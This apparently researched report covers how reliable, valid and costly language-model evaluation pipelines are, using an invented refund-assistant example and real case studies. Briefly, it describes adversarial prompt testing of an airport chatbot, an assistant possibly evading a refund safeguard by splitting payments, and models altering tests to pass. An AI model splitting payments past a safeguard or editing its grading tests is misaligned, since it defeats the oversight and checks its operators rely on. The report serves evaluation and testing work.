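# The robustness of evaluation pipelines for language model systems: realism, cost, and how evaluations are themselves tested

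## What an evaluation pipeline is and when it is robust

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. To evaluate one, people give it tasks, record what it does and turn the record into a score. Buyers use these scores to choose models, and developers check them after each change. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act also requires certain providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them by standardised protocols, but the Act gives little guidance on what such an evaluation should entail, as El Filali and Bedar point out in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026). Technical guidance is also at an early stage. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a first draft that the US standards institute NIST released for comment in January 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

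An evaluation pipeline is everything that turns a model into a score: tasks, prompts, scaffold, environment, model access, grader and averaging. El Filali and Bedar call the pipeline an instrument, and like other instruments it can be inaccurate for reasons unrelated to what it measures.

The rest of this report uses an invented example of a shop that wants an assistant to handle refund requests. Its staff first test the bare model by asking it 100 written questions about the refund policy and comparing its replies with an answer key. They then test the system, which is the model plus everything customers will use it through: a retrieval step that fetches the relevant policy page, a database of orders, and a safeguard that blocks any refund above $200 until a person approves it. In this second test, a simulated customer writes in, and the assistant has to look up the order and either pay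 or decline the refund. The bare model scores 92% and the system scores 80%.

### The parts, and how each can mislead

The tasks in an evaluation can contain mistakes. If the answer key still gives the old 14-day return window, a correct reply is marked wrong. Published tests have similar problems. In τ-bench, a customer-service test, agents (models that act through tools over many steps) issue refunds and change bookings for simulated users. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found flawed answers or ambiguous instructions in the other 24.

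τ-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule on which many people compare systems. Benchmarks also age. Saturation sets in when the strongest systems all score so high that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. Contamination occurs when a model's training data include the benchmark, so that a good score may reflect memory.

The format of a prompt can greatly change a model's score. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for five models on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, in two common formats. In one format, the model rates how likely the text of each possible answer is as a continuation of the question; in the other, it sees lettered options and picks a letter. With lettered options, Mistral-7B rose from 50.1% to 72.4%, while Falcon-7B fell from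 40.2% to 25.9%. These models are old and the gaps may differ for newer ones, but a reader who saw only the 72.4% could not have known how much of it came from the format.

The scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and control logic that lets a model act as an agent. Suppose the shop's scaffold stops after three database queries, and an order that shipped in several parcels needs five. The assistant fails every such task, and a better model would fail them too. (El Filali and Bedar use "harness" for the scaffold. Anthropic, the AI company, uses "evaluation harness" for the software that runs the tasks and records the steps, and "harness" has that second sense here.)

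The environment is whatever the assistant acts on, in this case the order database. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. If the harness does not restore the database between rollouts, the refund from the first attempt is still there during the second, so the assistant correctly declines to issue another and is marked as failing. Files left behind by an earlier attempt can also help an agent pass.

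Model access covers the provider that runs the model and the settings it uses. A server may cut off the end of an overlong prompt without warning, so the model fails a question it never received. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, warns that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. It tells evaluators to record the provider and whether safeguards were on. If the shop's staff turn off the $200 safeguard to save time, they are testing a different product from the one customers will use. Published papers often omit even the model version. Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models*, cite an analysis of 212 papers in which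 only 29.3% gave it.

A grader then decides whether the attempt succeeded. It may be a rule, a test program, a person or another language model (an LLM judge). Anthropic separates the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, the final state of the environment. A grader that checks only the assistant's last message will pass "your refund is on its way" when the database holds no refund. Laskar and colleagues report that, even for short answers, errors in the scripts that extract them from wordy replies can shift results by more than 10% on many tasks. An LLM judge handles varied wording better, but it tends to give higher scores to longer answers and to answers from its own model family. This problem has no clean solution because, as Biderman and colleagues observe, the best automated tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being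 tested.

The method of averaging can change an evaluation's result. Suppose 80 of the shop's 100 system tasks are simple returns, of which the assistant gets 90% right, and 20 are disputes, of which it gets 40% right. The average over tasks is 80%, and the average of the two category scores is 65%. Both are correct, but a shop whose main trouble is disputes should care more about the second. Biderman and colleagues report that the same choice changes scores by several percentage points on MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects.

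### Does it repeat, does it mean what it claims, does it survive change?

Psychologists have long distinguished between a test's reliability and its validity, and *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) applies this distinction to AI. An evaluation is reliable if its measurements are replicable and consistent, and valid if it properly measures the ability it is meant to measure. Robustness is a further property, which *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) defines as the stability of results under reasonable variations, such as a reworded prompt or a different judge.

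Reliability is the easiest to check, because you only have to run the test again. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer, reports a steady 90.8 ± 1.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting over five runs of OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. *AgBench* (2026), which tests agents on personal devices, found that success counts varied by up to 6 tasks out of 60, or ten percentage points, across three runs. A lead of four or five points between two devices in a single run would therefore mean very little. Setting the model's temperature (the control for randomness in its output) to zero does not remove all the variation, because other sources remain, such as how the provider groups requests for processing.

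Validity is harder to achieve, and repeating the test doesn't improve it. The grader that relies on the assistant's last message will make the same mistake every time, so the shop will get a stable but wrong number. This is a failure of outcome validity, because a "pass" does not mean that the task was done. The bare model's 92% may be a good measure of whether the model can answer questions about the policy, and it becomes misleading only when the shop's managers take it as a measure of handling refunds. That is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a benchmark measures the ability it is said to measure. Fidelity, how closely a test's result matches what would happen in real use, also depends on how realistic the test conditions are.

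τ-bench shows how separate these properties can be. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full airline set with the 26 sound tasks, accuracy rose and so did calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its success. That makes sense, since a faulty key makes an agent that was rightly confident look overconfident. Consistency from run to run did not reliably improve. Repairing the key made the scores more meaningful and left the agents about as erratic as before.

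A drop in score after a change to the test can mean that the test is fragile or that the assistant is. Suppose the staff reword every customer message without changing its meaning, and the assistant's score falls from 80% to 70%. If customers really write in the new way, the assistant is fragile, and the original test overstated its quality by sampling too few phrasings. If no customer would write that way, the drop matters much less. Calling an evaluation robust therefore requires saying which changes count as reasonable, and that depends on the intended use.

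Researchers use "reliability" in different senses. Rabanser and colleagues use it for a property of the agent, made up of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Laskar and colleagues use it to mean trust that outcomes are as intended, which is closer to validity. Here, "reliability" and "robustness" refer to the evaluation unless the text names the agent.

### What an evaluation costs

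The running cost of an evaluation is a product:

cost = tasks × repeats × configurations × (cost of a rollout + cost of grading it)

A configuration is one combination of model, prompt, scaffold and settings. Suppose the shop wants to compare four configurations on 100 tasks with five repeats. That takes 100 × 5 × 4 = 2,000 rollouts. For the bare model, a rollout is one short reply that costs a cent, and matching it against the key costs almost nothing, so the bill is about $20. For the system, if a rollout costs 60 cents and an LLM judge adds 15, the same 2,000 rollouts cost 2,000 × $0.75 = $1,500.

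Most of the increase comes from the number of steps. If the assistant adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) to the record at each of ten steps, and reprocesses the whole record each time, it handles 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for a single reply. The simulated customer is often a model too, which adds to the bill. The harness must restore the database for every rollout, and the grader must inspect the database as well as a long conversation. *EarlyEval* (2026) notes that multi-step rollouts make agent benchmarks faithful to real use but also costly. One pass over SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model. A team tuning an agent repeats the pass after every modification, so thirty passes at $300 each cost $9,000.

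Time can limit an evaluation more than money does. *AgBench* ran 60 tasks once in each of 32 configurations, and these 1,920 runs took about 440 hours of device time, or roughly 14 minutes each. Repeating everything twice more would have added about 880 hours. *AgBench* instead repeated only the 60 tasks for each architecture on one graphics card at two levels of load. This was a sensible way to save time, but the stability of results on the other devices remains an assumption.

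The formula also leaves out the cost of building the test. According to *EvalBuilder* (2026), high-fidelity evaluation often requires specialised sandboxes (isolated environments where an agent can act without causing harm), comprehensive test suites and field-specific verification procedures. For a small shop, building these may well cost more than running the evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls it an open research question whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice.

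### When two evaluations rank the same systems

A cheaper evaluation is often good enough if it ranks systems in the same order as the full one, even if it doesn't reproduce every score. Rank correlation measures how closely the two orders agree, from 1 (the same order) to -1 (the reverse). Suppose the shop tries four candidate models, A to D, in a full test and in a shortened one.

| Model | Full test | Rank | Short test | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
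|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1 | 78% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 71% | 2 | 66% | 3 | 1 |
| C | 64% | 3 | 69% | 2 | 1 |
| D | 50% | 4 | 52% | 4 | 0 |

Spearman's version of the measure is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of systems and S is the sum of the squared differences. Here it gives 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Kendall's version compares the order of each pair of systems. Five of the six pairs are in the same order in both tests and one is not, which gives (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. It matters which version a paper reports, because the two give different values for the same orderings.

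A correlation of 0.8 is weak evidence when only four systems are compared. Four systems can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those score 0.8 or more, so an evaluation that ranked at random would do this well one time in six. The correlation is also 0.8 if the swap is between A and B, in which case the shop buys the wrong model. And because it depends only on the order of the models, it would not change if the short test had scored every model 20 points too high.

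When Biderman and colleagues tested five models on ARC in two formats, changing the format raised Mistral-7B's score by 22 points and lowered Falcon-7B's by 14, but the models' ranking barely changed. Only Falcon-7B and GPT-NeoX-20B traded places, and the gap between them was smaller than the margin of error in both formats. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings was 0.9. Comparing scores across formats, however, would be a serious mistake. Mixtral-8x7B beat Mistral-7B in both formats, but a reader who compared Mixtral's 56.7% in one with Mistral's 72.4% in the other would conclude that Mistral was better.

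### Testing the test

Benchmarking an evaluation means testing the pipeline itself. One way is to compare it with a more expensive reference. The shop could ask experienced staff to grade a representative sample of conversations, then measure how often the LLM judge agrees with them. *EarlyEval*, which saves money by predicting an agent's outcome before the rollout ends, checks whether its predictions preserve each agent's success rate and the overall ranking from full runs. The weakness of this method is that matching the reference also means matching its errors. A cheap test that perfectly matched the original 50 airline tasks would also have matched the 24 bad ones.

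Sometimes there is no reference to compare an evaluation against, as is the case for the model-written evaluations in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026). The paper has another agent compare two candidate evaluations and pick a winner, or a tie, on each of five dimensions. It also measures the share of agents for which the generated evaluation code runs without error and gives a meaningful result on the first try. The second measure is less demanding but gives better evidence, since the first is still one model's opinion of another's work.

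Another approach is to disturb the pipeline on purpose. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, wrote five paraphrases of every instruction, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 0.2. Most of their 15 models coped with the failing tools, but the models differed widely in how sensitive they were to paraphrase. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also rewords benchmark questions and checks whether the models' ranking holds. Making a change that should affect the score is just as useful. If the shop disconnects the order database and the score hardly drops, the tasks never needed the database, and the test does not measure what the staff thought it did.

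Evaluators can also test the pipeline on cases whose right answer they know. Bordes and colleagues recommend trial runs with known-good and known-bad systems. For the shop, a correct solution written by a staff member should pass every task, and a script that replies "done" and changes nothing should do badly. But if 40 of the 100 tasks call for declining the refund, and the grader checks only the database, the script scores 40%. El Filali and Bedar treat a task that every system fails in every attempt as a sign of a broken task or grader until someone has ruled that out. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) proposes using language models as auditors that compare a benchmark's instructions, reference programs, scoring scripts and software environments with one another. These auditors also need to be tested on known cases to measure how many faults they miss.

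The method that takes the least work uses only scores that already exist. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compares how well a benchmark separates models (signal) with how much its scores fluctuate by chance (noise). Across 30 benchmarks and 375 open-weight models, benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio were more reliable guides for decisions that developers base on small experiments. Such statistics can quickly expose a useless benchmark, but they can't show that a benchmark is good, because a grader that simply rewarded long replies might still separate the shop's four candidates clearly and do so again the next day.

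## Testing a deployed application instead of a model

The shop's customers will deal only with the full assistant, not the bare model. The staff could get advice on testing such a product from Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide that Singapore's AI Safety Institute wrote for a series by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It adapts a testing process from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency. Companies in a public testing programme have followed similar steps with real products, and their accounts show where the steps get hard.

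### The steps in Singapore's guidance

Evaluators start by listing what the system can do and how each feature could fail. In Singapore AISI's example, which also involves refunds, a general-purpose model might invent a historical fact, a customer-service chatbot might invent a refund policy, and an assistant that can take actions might process the wrong refund or claim to have done something it hasn't. For each failure, evaluators work out which safeguard should catch it, what would happen if that safeguard failed, and how much damage that would do. They then use the answers to decide how much to test each risk. The shop would put far more effort into testing for a $2,000 payment that skips approval than for a clumsy greeting.

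Evaluators should next recreate production conditions by accessing the system the way its users do, with every tool, filter and safeguard in place and any memory of earlier sessions. They must also isolate the test from live services, which makes it less realistic. The shop can't let a test pay out real money, so it has to replace the payment service with a copy. If the copy always responds immediately, the staff won't see whether the assistant pays twice when the real service times out and the customer asks again. Singapore AISI counts unavailable tools and malformed tool outputs among the risks, so a good copy also has to fail in realistic ways.

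The test data should represent the system's purpose, cover all the relevant topics and failure modes, and reflect how users write. Singapore AISI suggests mapping the categories first, choosing cases from each, and starting with a small sample to catch early problems. A sample that represents typical use can miss rare failures. If one message in 500 is an attempt at fraud, a random sample of 100 messages will contain none about four times in five, so the staff have to add some on purpose. The raw average then no longer predicts what customers will experience. For example, the shop's assistant succeeds on 40% of disputes and 90% of other tasks, and disputes are 20% of the test. If they make up only 5% of real requests, the expected success rate is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 40% = 87.5%, compared with 80% in the test.

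Metrics should cover both the outcome and how the system reached it. For a system with a fixed workflow, evaluators can check whether it called the right tools in the right order. A more open-ended agent may reach the same goal by another path, so that check would be misleading. Singapore AISI recommends checking milestones and the final state instead. It also recommends comparing what an agent did with what it claims to have done, and recording response time and cost.

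There is no universal standard for a passing score, so Singapore AISI offers two alternatives. Evaluators can name failures that are unacceptable whatever the overall score, then fix and retest the system until none remain. They can also compare the system with its previous version, with people doing the same job, or with similar systems. For the shop, any refund above $200 without approval could be an unacceptable failure, while the staff can't judge whether 80% on ordinary requests is good until they know how often their human colleagues get them right. Tests can still miss unacceptable failures. If the safeguard fails 3% of the time, a test with 100 large refunds will show no failures about one time in twenty.

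To find out why a system underperforms, evaluators break the results down by category, read the logs and test individual components. They should also keep monitoring the system after launch, because its users and connected services change.

### Three applications under test

In February 2025, IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had built or bought AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, every application had to be live or intended to go live, and an outside party had to test the application itself, not just its model. Sixteen of the applications were already in production. The testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in public-facing products. The pilot later became a permanent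 programme, and by May 2026 the foundation counted 30 tested applications from 14 sectors.

One of the original 17 was AskMax, a chatbot that answers travellers' questions for Singapore's Changi Airport. It filters each question, retrieves airport information, writes a reply with a language model and checks the reply before sending it. AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes tests of AskMax by two firms. PRISM Eval sent about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, such as hate and illegal activities, to a copy of the production chatbot. An LLM judge rated each reply from -2 (complete refusal) to +4 (detailed harmful information), and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure of the chatbot. Guardrails AI looked for invented facts, toxic language and needless refusals, using about 100 simulated conversations on each topic. Its copy of the chatbot included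 a snapshot of the live knowledge base, and one judge split replies into claims and checked each against that snapshot.

Both firms had trouble interpreting the results. Guardrails AI needed three or four rounds of adjustment before its judges matched the criteria it had agreed with the airport, and its staff then checked a sample by hand. PRISM Eval found no accepted threshold for a "sufficiently robust" public chatbot. It compared AskMax with bare models on its own leaderboard, but acknowledged that the comparison was limited because AskMax is so different from them. PRISM Eval's tool was also designed mainly for bare models, and the case study recommends adding techniques suited to full applications. Without such techniques, even 27,000 attacks could miss a weakness that a few better-chosen ones would find.

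In a 2026 case, the testing firm Knovel Engineering tested an internal chatbot before its launch at City Developments Limited, a property company. Managers could use the chatbot to query business data in the areas their accounts allowed. Knovel tried seven accounts against four areas of data, over about 1,000 interactions. AI Verify Foundation's *CityInsights* reports that the access controls generally held against direct requests but sometimes failed over longer conversations. Single-question tests would have missed these failures. Knovel also asked for the same figure in different words and compared the answers with the app's own tables. For one property, the chatbot gave the average remaining lease as 0.02 years in one reply and 0.0177 in another, and it sometimes answered "unknown" when the figure existed. The underlying data were correct, and the errors came from how the system retrieved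 them.

After the company fixed the access problem and the inconsistent numbers, Knovel ran the tests again. The fixes worked, but the chatbot now refused to explain how it had reached its answers, although it had explained them properly before. Retesting only the original faults would have missed this new one.

The third case involved a tool at Changi General Hospital that reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight key facts and recommends when the patient should return. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the consulting firm SoftServe tested the tool on about 100 old reports with correct answers from medical experts, checking the facts and the recommendation separately. Sometimes the recommendation was right even though a fact was wrong, because several findings can lead to the same advice. Testing the recommendation alone would have missed these errors,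 which could matter for the next patient. SoftServe also wrote the medical guidelines into a program to check the tool's reasoning, but found that the program did not cover some unusual cases.

These case studies are good evidence about testing methods but weak evidence about how well the applications work. The hospital's results are confidential, and neither chatbot report gives failure rates. The deployers also volunteered for publication, so the sample may lean towards companies that expected to look respectable.

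### Six dimensions of realism

A test can resemble real use in some respects and not in others. At least six can vary separately:

- Components: whether the test includes the retrieval step, safeguards and other software around the model.
- Environment: the data, tools and connected services the system acts on, including their faults.
- Tasks: what the test asks the system to do, and in what proportions.
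- Users: how people phrase requests, what they leave out and how they respond.
- Budget: the time, tokens, tool calls and money the system may use on a task.
- Success: what counts as having done the job.

The shop could build two quite different tests, each with a fair claim to be realistic.

| Dimension | Old customer emails, sent to the bare model | Full copy of the system, with simulated customers |
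|---|---|---|
| Components | Model only | Retrieval, order database and $200 safeguard |
| Environment | Staff paste the order details into the prompt | Restored database, payment service that never fails |
| Tasks | Real requests in their real proportions | Requests invented by staff, one policy rule each |
| Users | Real wording, but customers cannot reply | Polite customers who answer every question |
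| Budget | One reply | Same limit on queries as in production |
| Success | Staff approve of the reply | Database holds the correct refund |

The emails would show how often customers ask for things that the policy doesn't cover, which staff inventing requests from the policy might never think of. They couldn't show whether the assistant looks up the wrong order. The full copy could, but its score would be too high if real customers forget their order numbers or change their story halfway through. Averaging the six dimensions into one realism score would hide these differences. (Simulated customers have problems of their own, which a later section covers.)

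The pilot's tests were uneven in the same way. PRISM Eval's copy of AskMax had realistic components, but the attacks were better suited to bare models. The hospital test used real medical reports, but the staff had changed the system slightly, altering its prompt so that it listed the eight facts in a form a program could read. This change made the test possible, but prompt format can affect scores a great deal, so someone should also have checked that the altered tool performed like the original.

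Leaving components out of a test is risky because faults often lie outside the model. Resaro, a firm that tested an anti-money-laundering assistant in the pilot, found that the same model could pass tests for invented facts in one system and fail them in another, depending on the prompt's structure and the subject matter. In AI Verify Foundation's *Ultra mAinds x AIQURIS x AIDX* (2025), some translations failed intermittently without a clear pattern, so the testers recommended monitoring the individual software components. Testing the language model alone would not have reliably found either problem.

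Tasks need enough detail to have one right answer. Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research*, which describes a test of a legal research tool, reports that small changes in how a question is framed can change the correct answer. This makes it harder to test a system's consistency by rewording questions. For example, "Can I still return this?" may imply that the return window has closed, which "Can I return this?" does not, so an assistant could answer the two differently and be right both times.

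A larger budget in testing than in deployment is easy to overlook and can make the application look better than it is. If the shop's test allows 50 database queries and the live assistant stops after three, the assistant will resolve orders in the test that it can't resolve for customers. A budget that is too tight also distorts results, though relaxing it doesn't always help. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 5, 10 or 20 minutes for scientific tasks and found that extra time helped only when an agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it.

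Defining success may be the hardest of the six. AI Verify Foundation's *HTX x Knovel* (2025) reports that testers of an assistant for Singapore's Home Team Science and Technology Agency struggled to tell useful inferences from made-up claims, because the model often drew conclusions from its sources instead of quoting them. The shop has the same difficulty when a customer asks whether a scratched lamp counts as "damaged" and the policy doesn't define the word. The staff must decide whether a sensible guess passes before they can automate the grading.

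### From the agent to the people and the institution around it

Even a test that is realistic on all six dimensions measures only the assistant. In a summary of their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation* (October 2026), Chen, Rabanser and colleagues say they want researchers to study agents at three levels: what agents can do, how they work with people, and how they affect institutions and incentives. They argue that results at one level "are not guaranteed to translate to another", and give the example of a trial by the research organisation METR in which developers took longer on tasks when they used AI tools.

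Suppose 100 customers request refunds above $200 and the assistant recommends the wrong decision on 20. If the employee who approves large refunds catches 15 of these errors, five get through. If the employee comes to trust the assistant and catches only five, 15 get through, although the assistant and its score are unchanged. At the level of the institution, customers might learn which excuses the assistant accepts, or the shop might cut staff and leave nobody to handle disputes. The pilot focused on technical testing of the application, so it left out many of these effects, even though more than two thirds of its applications had a person in the loop.

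We can still learn something about the higher levels from testing the agent. An assistant that finds the wrong order half the time is unlikely to help the employee who approves refunds. Good test results are weaker evidence that the assistant will help, because that also depends on how people use it. Chen and colleagues add that evaluators can ask whether an agent automates a task or whether it improves a person's work, and the answers may differ. An assistant that gets only 40% of disputes right is a poor replacement for staff, but it could still save them time by gathering the order history.

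Chen and colleagues recommend experimenting with other formats, including open-world evaluations. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for long, messy, real-world tasks that researchers study closely in small numbers instead of scoring automatically in bulk. In their first such evaluation, an AI agent had to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It succeeded with one manual intervention, which the researchers considered avoidable.

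One success like this shows that the task is possible, including the parts that depend on Apple, which a sandbox would have to imitate. It doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, and the store's rules may change before anyone repeats the attempt. Kapoor and colleagues present the method as an early warning of capabilities that may soon become widespread, and they still consider benchmarks important for tracking progress. The shop could do something equivalent by letting the assistant handle a few real disputes from start to finish while an employee reads every step. That might reveal a problem nobody had thought to test, but it would be a poor way to choose between two models whose scores differ by four points.

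### What isolated tests do better

Cheaper, more controlled tests are better suited to choosing between models that perform similarly, because that takes many repeats. Testing the full system costs the shop 75 times as much as testing the bare model, excluding staff time. At Changi Airport, PRISM Eval and the airport's team each spent about 50 hours on the adversarial test, and the chatbot's developer spent about a week building the connection. For the CityInsights test, the property company spent about 50 hours and Knovel spent 240. Few companies could repeat such tests after every prompt change.

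Isolated tests are also easier to compare. Two laboratories can check each other's results if they give the same questions, settings and answer key to the same version of a model. Tests of applications depend on the deployer's data and priorities. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot asked for standards under which two testers would reach the same result on the same system. AskMax had two testers, but they measured different risks, so neither could check the other's results.

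Wiedmann and colleagues ran coding agents in a fixed sandbox on four tasks from astrophysics and genomics. They varied the information the agent received, how it reasoned, whether the prompt told it to check its work, its time limit and its model, which made 432 configurations for each task. About 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts was between runs of the same configuration, so running each one only once would often have ranked the configurations wrongly. Repeated runs showed that information mattered more than time or model size. Giving agents a dedicated verification tool changed their behavior substantially, but asking them to verify their answers had little effect. To control these factors, the researchers had to give up some realism, and they shrank some of the tasks until an agent could finish within five minutes. All the models came from one family, so the ranking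 of the five factors may not hold for others.

The shop can find the assistant's faults in the same way. Suppose the assistant retrieves the right policy page 95% of the time, finds the right order 92% of the time, and makes the right decision 92% of the time when it has both. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the system should succeed on 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.92, or about 80%, of tasks. Staff can measure the effect of policy retrieval errors by giving the assistant the correct page. If the score rises to about 85%, those errors caused roughly a quarter of the failures, and buying a better model would not have fixed them.

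Some components are better tested in isolation. If the $200 safeguard is an ordinary line of code outside the model, a programmer can check it in a few seconds with refunds of $199, $200 and $201, which tests that line better than hundreds of simulated conversations would. The conversations are still needed to find out whether the assistant can get around the safeguard, for example by splitting a $300 refund into two payments of $150.

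## How scaffold, provider and token budget change a model's score

Two laboratories can compare results from an isolated test only if they run it the same way, and often they don't. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects their results, examined how much the differences matter. It began with GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions with four possible answers each. The test involves no tools, so an evaluator has little to choose beyond the prompt and the sampling settings. Four popular software libraries still run it in four different ways. (A system message is a standing instruction that comes before the question.)

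| Library | Temperature | System message | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | 0.0 | None | Think step by step |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | 0.5 | Varies by model | Think step by step, then end with a letter |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | 1.0 | None | Give the letter of the answer |
| Groq's openbench | 0.5 | "You are a helpful assistant." | End with a letter |

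Epoch tried different prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got average scores from 74% to 80% on a 198-question test. Epoch found that the differences were not statistically significant, though The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a press report on the comparison, presents them as an effect of the configuration. Six points is only 12 questions, and Epoch saw similar variation when it repeated the same setup. The settings may still matter a little, but there are too few questions to detect it.

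### The scaffold and the provider

The scaffold made a clearer difference. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and moved the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI, by up to 15 points. With about 500 tasks, gaps that large are well beyond what chance would produce.

Tools and instructions differ greatly from one scaffold to the next, and even a single instruction can matter. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which documents the organisation's own setup, gives an example. The prompt tells the model not to change the repository's tests, since the original tests will grade the repair. Without that warning, a model might sensibly rename a function, update the tests to match and then fail. In February 2026, Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly. It reran key models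 and now shows only the new results by default. Anyone who compared a January score with a March one would have mistaken the upgrade for progress in the models. (Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and a later section covers the problems with its tests. Scaffolds also differ in cost, which the next section takes up.)

For open models, which many companies host, the choice of provider can matter even more. Epoch ran five such models on GPQA Diamond through various providers and averaged four runs for each. One, GLM-4.6, scored about 80% at the best of 15 providers and below 40% at the two worst, according to The Decoder's description of Epoch's chart.

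Most of the causes Epoch found were unrelated to the model's knowledge of science. Some providers rejected requests because too many arrived at once. Others returned empty or unfinished replies, or set a lower length limit than they advertised. For gpt-oss, an intermediary service failed to pass the reasoning setting correctly to Amazon's servers, so the model performed the same at all three effort levels. Epoch retried each question up to three times, then counted any remaining error as a wrong answer. Under that rule, a model that would get 80% right scores 40% if half its replies never arrive.

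That 40% badly understates what the model can do, and Epoch normally reruns questions until the errors are gone before it publishes scores on its own site. But if the shop plans to use the unreliable provider, its customers will face the same missing replies, so the staff should count them. Epoch also found that providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than an established model. Readers should therefore be especially careful with scores from the first days after a release, when interest is highest.

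Even the interface used to send requests to a model can affect its score. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one. Both companies are describing their own products, but the effect is plausible because a standard interface may support only some of a model's features.

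### Tools and computing resources

Removing tools can halve a model's score. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reproduces four benchmarks, including MatSciBench, a set of materials science problems. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% with tools and 38% without them. Engineering problems often require long calculations, and a model can do these far more reliably by running a program than by writing out the arithmetic. Both scores are accurate measurements of different systems. The paper also reports that prompt design shifted accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and the same change could help on one type of task and hurt on another.

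Agents that write and run code also need memory and processing power. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out on the command line, did not match the official leaderboard. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) explains that each task comes with recommended resources. Anthropic's servers shut down a container (a kind of sandbox) as soon as it exceeded them, while the leaderboard's servers let containers exceed them briefly. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same scaffold at six resource levels, from the strict recommendation to no limit.

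| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict recommendation | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | Within chance of the baseline |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline |

Tripling the recommended resources removed most of the crashes but hardly changed the success rate, because most of the agents that crashed were going to fail anyway. Beyond that level, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. The agents were now solving tasks in ways that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages. Extra resources therefore made the test more stable up to about three times the recommendation, and easier beyond that. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points.

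Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points on such leaderboards until the setups are documented and matched. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processor limits in version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. They ran the tasks with generous limits and then chose final limits that did not affect the results. This is a good way to measure what an agent can do, though a company with small servers would learn more from testing on those servers.

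### Raising the token budget

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied the token budget in more detail in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It ran six models on five benchmarks with one scaffold. The models were three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, dating from May 2025 to March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times, five times with feedback after each submission on whether the answer was right, and five times with only a confirmation that the answer had been saved.

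The researchers allowed between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to process, the model summarised the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended if a separate LLM judge found that three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing. The researchers then compared success at these large budgets with success at the budgets other evaluators typically use.

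| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repairs | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
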